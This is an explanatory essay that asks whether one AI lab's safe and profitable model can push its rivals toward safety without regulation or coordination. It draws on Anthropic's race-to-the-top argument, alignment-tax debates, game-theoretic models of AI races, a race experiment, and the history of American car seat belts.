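# Can one lab's safe and profitable AI system change how its rivals behave without regulation or coordination?

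## The argument that a safe and profitable system would change rivals' behaviour

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people in and around these companies believe that one lab can make the others safer by example. They argue that if a lab builds a system that is safe and sells well, its rivals will copy the safety measures without a law or agreement requiring it, because they would otherwise lose customers, staff and investors to that lab. This would be a demonstration effect, in which others change their behaviour because one actor has shown that something is possible or profitable.

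Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has built much of its public identity on a version of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the argument's most prominent advocate. He also calls for laws, so it isn't obvious how much he means the argument to prove.

### What labs compete for, and why safety may suffer

Frontier labs compete for customers, for a small pool of researchers, and for capital to pay for computing power. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes multi-billion-dollar valuations and ever-growing pay packages. Training costs have also risen with each generation of models. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company for TIME, Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 between $30 million and $300 million, and expected later generations to cost about $1 billion and then $10 billion. A lab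 whose model disappoints may be unable to raise the money for the next one.

Labs also have little time for safety work. Amodei reckons that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of even six weeks gives up a large part of a lead (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

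A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company shortening its safety testing to release sooner, and the others shortening theirs to keep up. Every company ends up spending less on safety than it would like without gaining ground on the rest, and this can happen even if none of them is reckless. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this pressure harder to bear.

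Markets also tend to neglect externalities, which are harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller, because the price does not reflect them. A user who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot can switch to another, but the victims of a pathogen that a chatbot helped someone make were never its customers, so they cannot respond by switching.

The hoped-for alternative is a race to the top, in which firms match each other's safety measures to avoid losing customers, staff or reputation. Fear of falling behind drives both races, and which one a lab is in depends on whether the people it needs reward safety or speed.

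### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. A system can be both safe and valuable.
2. Outsiders can tell that it is safe.
3. Customers, staff or investors reward the lab for its safety.
4. Rivals can copy what the lab did.
5. What they copy is the safety that matters.

Safety is hard to judge from outside a lab. A buyer can measure a model's speed and accuracy in an afternoon, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented. Labs therefore offer indirect evidence of safety. One kind is a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Another is an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside the lab with access like an employee's. Labs also publish reports on the risks of their own models, but the value of these reports depends on the lab's candour. In *On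 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz values such reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined lab to game.

The reward in the third premise is a safety premium, meaning the extra sales, staff or capital that a firm gains because others believe its product is safer. Because the premium depends on belief, a firm with a good reputation can earn it without good safeguards. The premium also depends on what buyers care about. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." That is surely right, but reliability benefits the business itself. A bank can pay more for a model that doesn't invent figures without paying for protection against engineered pandemics, and rivals may copy only the reliability that the bank pays for. This is the main reason to keep the fifth premise separate from the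 fourth.

If a lab publishes its methods, it helps its rivals catch up and then has less of a premium to show investors. It can keep the premium by keeping its methods secret, but then its rivals learn nothing from them.

### The alignment tax and its history

The debate about the first premise is older than Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building a safe AI system rather than an equally useful unsafe one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Christiano distinguished two approaches. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups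 of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax through research. Hopes for a demonstration effect rest mostly on the second approach, because a developer who loses nothing by building safely doesn't need to be persuaded.

Later writers split the tax into parts. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separated performance, cost and date, because a safe system might work as well as an unsafe one and still be too expensive or arrive too late. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability, a development tax is the expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match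 its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.

Leike was pessimistic about markets because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike cautioned that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

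The same post also reported negative alignment taxes. Alignment training had sometimes raised scores on standard tests, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred models with such training to raw models of similar size. The reading list in GreaterWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes a September 2024 essay that argues for deliberately seeking a negative alignment tax. Others wrote of "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects both to help alignment and to raise its profits within about a year. One example might be a research assistant for scientists. Its users stake their reputations on its answers, so making its reasoning easy to check improves the product.

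In early 2025, members of the company AE Studio took the idea furthest in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. They compared alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and which many places now choose because it is cheap. They argued that alignment could likewise become "the competitively necessary choice", and listed ten recent papers in which techniques similar to safety measures had also improved performance.

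How far this supports the first premise depends on which models are compared. A model trained to be helpful and harmless is plainly a better product than a raw model, which just continues whatever text it receives, but it may not be better than a model trained only to be helpful. Leike's post acknowledges that the customers' preference does not account for content restrictions, which may carry their own alignment tax. A rival could therefore adopt the helpfulness training and skip the harmlessness training. The AE Studio essay also acknowledges in a footnote that methods like those it lists are highly unlikely to be enough to align superintelligent systems.

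### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic turned the idea into a business plan. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo in 2024 that the company's essential bet was "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something AI companies compete on.

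The fullest account came two months later, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei explains that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and then letting "market-like forces" induce them elsewhere, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He describes several ways these forces spread responsible practices.

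The simplest way for a lab to change its rivals' behaviour is to publish its technical safety innovations so that other companies can adopt them. This can work even if nobody rewards the first lab, but a technique has to be cheap or useful enough for a competitor to want it.

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each one who accepts: "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. The mechanism is believable, given how hard labs compete for researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and in the passage he names neither a practice nor a company that changed. Mowshowitz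 likes the dynamic but thinks candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

One sentence covers customers and the media, stating that a similar dynamic sometimes arises with them. This is a much weaker claim than Clark's 2024 bet, which was entirely about sales.

The last channel is public information about risk. If a lab shares detailed analyses of the dangers, society's oversight should improve. This channel works at least partly through voters and governments, so if it changes a rival's behaviour, it may do so through a law.

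Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they are implicit and decentralised, somewhat like Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also admits that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' behaviour, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A lab in second place can still have some influence. Mowshowitz uses this admission to argue against the strategy. He argues that Anthropic's example induces rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practice, which is a poor trade if the safety practice at the "top" is still woefully inadequate, and a worse one if a lab could set the example without leading.

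### Three claims of different strength

People who talk about a race to the top may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that when one lab shows a system can be safe and profitable, some rivals improve some of their practices. A stronger claim is that this makes safe conduct the profitable choice for every lab. The strongest is that it makes regulation and agreements unnecessary.

Hardly anyone disputes the weakest form of the argument, that competitive pressure can bring some safety improvements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticises relying on this pressure in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), but he accepts that it can help, for instance when users complain about an untrustworthy model. He argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every lab acts safely, a gap he calls the adoption problem. If a single careless lab could cause a disaster, safe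 conduct at most of the others would not prevent it. Labs may also adopt safety practices too late to help. For example, Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

AE Studio's essay predicts that a safe and profitable system would change rivals' behaviour, while Amodei has described such a change as an ambition. He told Perrigo that he wanted to end the prisoner's dilemma so that "everyone's incentivized to do the right thing". In that game, two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

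Few, if any, of the people who developed the argument claim that laws and agreements are unnecessary. Adler notes that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, called a race to the top sufficient, though media coverage sometimes suggests as much. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that the state should have legal power to stop dangerous deployments. In his November essay, he proposes federal legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He already hoped in 2024 that Anthropic's voluntary commitments would eventually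 inspire binding rules.

The strongest claim should still be tested, because a government deciding whether to legislate needs to know what would happen if it didn't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about.

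### What counts as regulation or coordination

Regulation here means a binding rule from a public authority about how companies build, test or release their products, with a penalty for breaking it. Coordination means an agreement among companies or governments in which each party acts relying on the others' promises. A lab that imitates a prosperous competitor is doing neither, even if every other lab does the same. But voluntary action can still be coordination. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies have reason to set up self-regulation together if each expects to be better off when all behave responsibly. An industry code of that sort needs no statute, but it depends on an agreement and not only on one lab's example.

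Liability, a company's duty to pay for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care, is one of three influences on the border between market forces and regulation. It prescribes no particular safeguard, and Askell and colleagues list it separately from both, but it is law, and it makes companies pay for some externalities that customers would ignore. Amodei wants liability alongside regulation and says it is not enough alone.

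Public purchasing is a market force when an agency buys the safer product because it needs one, but it is closer to regulation when the state uses its contracts to steer an industry. Although AE Studio expresses confidence in competition in its essay, it also asks for this kind of preferential contracting, along with grants and computing credits.

The threat of regulation is the hardest influence to separate out, because a company may copy a rival's safety policy to please customers or to head off a bill, and the policy looks the same either way. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity of labs' safety frameworks does not prove that Anthropic's example caused it, since all the labs faced the same regulatory pressure. Dates help a little, because frontier labs began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but California and New York law now require them, according to Anthropic's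 *Policy on the AI Exponential* from June 2026. A lab that publishes its first framework now may simply be obeying the law.

### Five questions for each case

Cars, power tools, robotaxis and AI models differ in many ways, but the same questions apply to all of them:

1. What did the company show, and to whom? A crash test on television reaches buyers, while a technical paper reaches engineers at other firms.
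2. What did the safety measure cost, and what did it earn? The cost includes delay and lost performance, and the earnings should come from the safety itself rather than from a product that was better anyway.
3. What did rivals do, and when? An imitation that arrives decades later, or only at some firms, is a weak result if the danger is near.
4. What law or agreement was in play, including liability, public purchasing and the threat of a new rule?
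5. Which safety measures spread, and which did not? Rivals may take up the ones that please customers and leave those that protect everybody else.

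## A simple model of two competing labs

Two labs sell similar AI models and split sales of 100 between them. Each must choose whether to build its next model Safe, taking precautions that cost t (the alignment tax), or Fast, skipping them. If both labs make the same choice, they sell 50 each. If they choose differently, d of sales moves to the Fast lab because it releases earlier or offers a more capable model, and m of sales (the safety premium) moves to the Safe lab because it has demonstrated safety.

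Call the labs A and B, and treat sales minus t as profit. If B goes Fast, A earns 50 by going Fast too and 50 + m − d − t by going Safe, so Safe is better when m − d − t is above zero. If B goes Safe, A earns 50 − t by going Safe too and 50 + d − m by going Fast, so Safe is better when −t is greater than d − m. Both tests rearrange into the same condition:

m > t + d

Neither lab therefore has to guess what the other will do. If the premium exceeds the cost of safety plus the sales a lab would gain from speed, both choose Safe. If the premium is smaller than that, both choose Fast. The table gives each lab's profit in three cases.

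| Case | t | d | m | Both Fast | Safe lab facing a fast one | Fast lab facing a safe one | Both Safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 | Both go Fast |
| After the demonstration | 2 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 53 | 45 | 48 | Both go Safe |
| Buyers recognise safety half the time | 2 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 43 | 55 | 48 | Both go Fast |

At the start, the premium is 5, but it would have to exceed 25 for a lab to gain by going Safe. A lab that went Safe alone would earn 30 while its rival earned 60. Then one lab demonstrates a safe system that is cheap to build and that buyers want, so t falls to 2 and m rises to 20. The premium now exceeds the new threshold of 17, so both labs go Safe and earn 48 each without any law or agreement, as advocates of the demonstration effect hope.

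It is also fragile. If buyers can recognise the safer product only half the time, m drops to 10 and both labs choose Fast again, even though the safe system is still available, cheap and appealing to buyers. With these numbers, buyers would have to recognise safety more than 85% of the time (17 out of 20), which would be difficult because outsiders find safety so hard to judge.

### What the condition leaves out

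The condition does not include harm to outsiders. If each fast model caused expected damage of 1,000 to people who never bought it, the numbers in the table and both labs' choices would stay the same. A precaution that protects nobody can also satisfy the condition if buyers find it convincing.

A law can make a lab's payoff include the harm it causes. If courts make a fast lab pay L on average for the damage it does, the payoff from going Fast falls by L whatever the rival does, and the condition becomes m + L > t + d. In the first row of the table, any L above 20 would make both labs go Safe even without a demonstration.

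Both labs would also earn more if the safety premium disappeared, either because buyers stopped caring about safety or because they could no longer compare it. Both would then go Fast and earn 50 each, instead of going Safe and earning 48 each. Each lab goes Safe to take sales from the other, but when both do it, these gains cancel out and both still pay t. So the industry as a whole has some reason to keep safety hard to compare, and an agreement between the labs could just as well be an agreement to go Fast.

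This weakens the case for moving first. The pioneer earns 53 while it is alone and 48 once its rival has copied it, compared with 50 if neither had moved. Over a twelve-month product cycle, it gains from moving first only if it stays alone for at least about five months. A lab that expects to be copied at once might prefer not to move, unless it fears that its rival will.

The model treats safety as a single choice, but a real lab can adopt some precautions and not others, so the condition applies to each one separately. A safeguard that earns no premium, such as one that protects only outsiders, spreads only if t + d is below zero, meaning it makes the product cheaper or better on balance.

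A demonstration can change t by giving rivals a method they would otherwise have had to invent. It can also change m by showing buyers what they could ask for and showing investors that buyers will pay. It affects d much less. A careful lab that keeps its customers might convince others that they had overestimated d, but the actual value of being early depends on the market. Even if a demonstration reduced t to zero, labs would still go Fast whenever d exceeded m. For labs to stop going Fast in the first row, t would have to fall below −10, which means safety work would have to improve the product by more than 10.

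### The cost of safety

In the example, t is fixed, but safety may become more expensive as models become more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning the market, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm every lab.

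In their model, the number θ measures the size of the alignment tax. When performance rises by 1%, the same amount of safety work yields about θ% less safety. θ can be zero or negative if only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example, since few people would buy a capable but dangerous one.

For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how strongly safety responds to extra computing power and β does the same for performance. Labs respond to the lower price by buying more computing power for both purposes, and the extra performance can undo more safety than the extra safety work adds. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall to about 71% of what they were when θ is 2, but rise by about 41%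 when θ is 0. Evidence that safety is inexpensive for today's models therefore doesn't establish how much it will cost for the next ones.

In the same paper's model, helping a careful lab can reduce safety. A large enough subsidy to one lab can bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can take its time, but a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Helping a lab that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more worried often reduces it. A safety premium isn't a subsidy, but it also pays for computing power, so a similar problem could arise when a moderately careful lab earns one. Jensen and colleagues found these equilibria numerically, in a model where labs choose once and cannot leave the market.

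### Who pays for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most favourable account of the safety premium. In this account, one provider sells access to its language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the loss. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

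Tsoy finds that the competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so part of what it gains from investing comes from its rivals' losses. The two labs in the example earn 48 instead of 50 for the same reason. Competition doesn't always raise safety, because it also shrinks each business's profits, which gives the business less reason to invest.

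The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because, in the main version of the model, it bears none of the cost of accidents and profits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. If it sells subscriptions and has half of the bargaining power, it keeps half of the value that its safety work creates for its business customers. It may therefore invest too little even when the customers would together gladly pay for more, because each of them bargains alone. The customers then do more of the safety training themselves.

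These results suggest that there is a market for the kind of reliability that business customers value. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy's model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a second lab would copy the first.

### The pull of speed

By contrast, formal models of AI races include disasters that hurt everybody but mostly leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product. They are best read as accounts of d.

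Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much a team loses when another wins. Both effects are stronger when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

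A later extension, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), shows how enmity works. If n firms have equal chances of winning, each expects a payoff of

S × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]

where S is the probability of a safe outcome and e is enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two firms and no enmity, the payoff is simply S, so each firm cares about safety and not about who wins. With full enmity it is S/2, because a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to the loser. A safe product on the market gives such firms cheaper precautions to copy, but it doesn't make losing any less costly.

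*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which each firm divides scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

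Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

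A related paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reaches a stronger conclusion, that making the catastrophe larger does nothing to deter the race. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when each player deploys. This is plausible only if a lab believes that its own restraint would barely change the danger. If holding back makes the lab itself safer, the size of the catastrophe matters, as it does in the models below.

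The Chicago model offers some hope for a lab acting alone. According to UChicago News, if one company can credibly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down as well. They slow down because they have less to fear from that company, not because they learn that safety pays, as they would in a demonstration effect. The promise therefore has to be believable, and a profitable safe product isn't in itself a promise about future speed.

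*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative estimates of how much rivals would slow down. In its model, three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic stake and competes for a commercial prize, with better odds for labs that arrive earlier. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

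Gan asks how much danger another month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab the answer is about 8.3% a month, measured in cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time), and it has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because money that arrives later is worth less.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50%, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
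- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%.

If all three labs follow the same rule, only the 0.25% remains, because one of them wins the prize at any speed. The contest is d in the example, and here it is far larger than everything else.

In the model, racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, get through the most dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that would maximise their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others cut their research share to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

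When one of N evenly matched labs holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a lab's basic stake and speed up if it is less. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so a small act of restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs. This suggests the Chicago result is less general than it first appears.

In Gan's model, lowering t by spreading better safety methods reduces the risk but doesn't solve the problem, partly because labs respond by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if labs kept their old pace.

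These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs spend half of their computing power on research, which partly explains the contest's large share. Gan also measures each force's contribution a second way, by removing each in turn and averaging over the two possible orders. By that measure, the contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but only 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. The model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' choices, so it excludes any safety premium that might offset the prize.

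### What rivals can see

A lab may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rival has done the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

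The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above 1, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.

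One lab's example might matter most in this middle range. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by continuing to race. If the rival catches up and then matches its slower pace, slowing down is more profitable. Because the better choice depends on what the rival does next, anything that changes the leader's expectations could change its behaviour. The theory establishes that both equilibria exist, but not how firms would move from one to the other.

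In this model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But when danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing remains a possible equilibrium no matter how close the pace of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. If the delay is six months and g is one half, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. An embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress. A safe product on the market would not, because it reveals only what the lab has chosen to release.

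*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), deals with trust between rival firms. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of going further outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

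In a further version of the model, each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can hurt at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

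*Racing to the Precipice* finds, apparently to the contrary, that danger increases when teams know more about each other. The difference is probably due to timing. Teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so learning that the race is close gives them a reason to cut corners, and they can't respond later to what the others chose. Firms that act repeatedly can speed up if a rival does, and expecting that response helps keep both of them slow. The repeated version is more realistic for frontier labs, which make such decisions many times a year.

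### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants online and put them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

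Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these differences. One caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, but the discussion and the signs of the statistics indicate less, as one would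 expect.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the rival's last move best predicted a player's next choice. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

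The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

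Participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and they played for small sums over about nine rounds. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment, like the condition m > t + d, left out harm to outsiders. It also had no customers, and a player who chose Safe could not earn anything from a reputation for safety. Even without any such safety premium, a player's move, whether safe or unsafe, made the next player more likely to respond with the same kind of move.

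## Seat belts, airbags and stability control in cars

Unlike the players in that experiment, carmakers can profit from a reputation for safety, and they have tried to since the 1950s. Volvo's seat belt is the most famous example. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recounts how Volvo gave the design away and prospered, and argues that American AI needs a "Volvo moment".

Cars make a good test of this idea because the adoption record is unusually detailed. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, estimates the share of new American cars that had each safety device in every model year from 1960 to 2012. These estimates can be compared with the dates when each device became mandatory.

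### Ford's 1956 safety package

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with a package called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash were standard, while seat belts and interior padding were optional. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

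General Motors (GM) had decided not to offer belts, but it changed its mind within a few months of Ford's launch. Ronan credits Ford's advertising for the change. No law required belts, although doctors had begun calling for federal standards. Robert McNamara, the Ford executive behind the campaign, had also warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did nothing.

GM's imitation was poor, however. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands of belt and judged 26 unacceptable, including belts that GM offered on its Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Buyers could not have seen these faults in a showroom and had no recognised standard to go by. The carmakers' association, which GM dominated, had helped stop the American Standards Association from writing one.

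Ford dropped the safety theme after a few months, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". Arbel repeats a complaint attributed to Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's share of the American market rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, a bad year for the whole industry, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford that winter, but it had just restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own.

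Ronan goes further and argues that safety sold well. Ford told the press that one buyer in seven had ordered belts (another count puts it at 11.2%), and it needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Padding sold better, at 45%. By comparison, 4% of buyers had chosen power steering in its first year and 25% automatic transmission. But six buyers in seven turned the belts down, so they were not a great success. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* is more cautious, saying that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet and that most buyers took no notice. That seems about right, as there was a safety premium but it was small.

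Ronan also repeats an allegation by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed their former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign, because talk of crashes put people off driving. If this is true, the rivals cooperated to keep safety out of competition, which the two-lab model allows for.

Simple lap belts spread anyway. Kahane estimates that 20% of new cars had them in 1960, 80% in 1964 and almost 100% in 1965, three years before the first federal belt standard. Wisconsin and other states had begun to require front belts by then, and carmakers had little reason to build separate cars for those states, so the spread may not have been fully voluntary. The estimates for 1960 to 1964 rise by exactly 15 points a year, so they are probably rough.

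### Volvo's open patent

A lap belt holds only the hips. In 1958 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a belt with a second strap across the chest, which the wearer could fasten with one hand. Volvo Cars says it fitted the belt as standard in Nordic markets from 1959 and in the front seats of all its cars from 1963, despite some initial resistance from customers. It also says it opened the patent to all carmakers immediately, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates that decision to around 1963.

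By 1963 at the latest, any carmaker could copy Volvo's proven three-point belt for free, but hardly any did in the United States. Kahane estimates that 0.65% of new cars had three-point front belts in model year 1967, and Volvo's exports may account for much of that. Federal rules required front shoulder belts from January 1968, and the share with three-point belts rose to about 27%. It then stalled, probably because carmakers could comply by fitting a separate shoulder strap. When the rules required a one-piece belt for 1974 models, the share rose from 26% to 100% in a year. Other countries may have adopted the belt sooner, but Volvo's example had almost no effect on the American market until the law changed.

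Fitting cars with seat belts did not get people to wear them either. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, put usage at under 20% of car occupants. Usage rose later, as states made wearing a belt compulsory.

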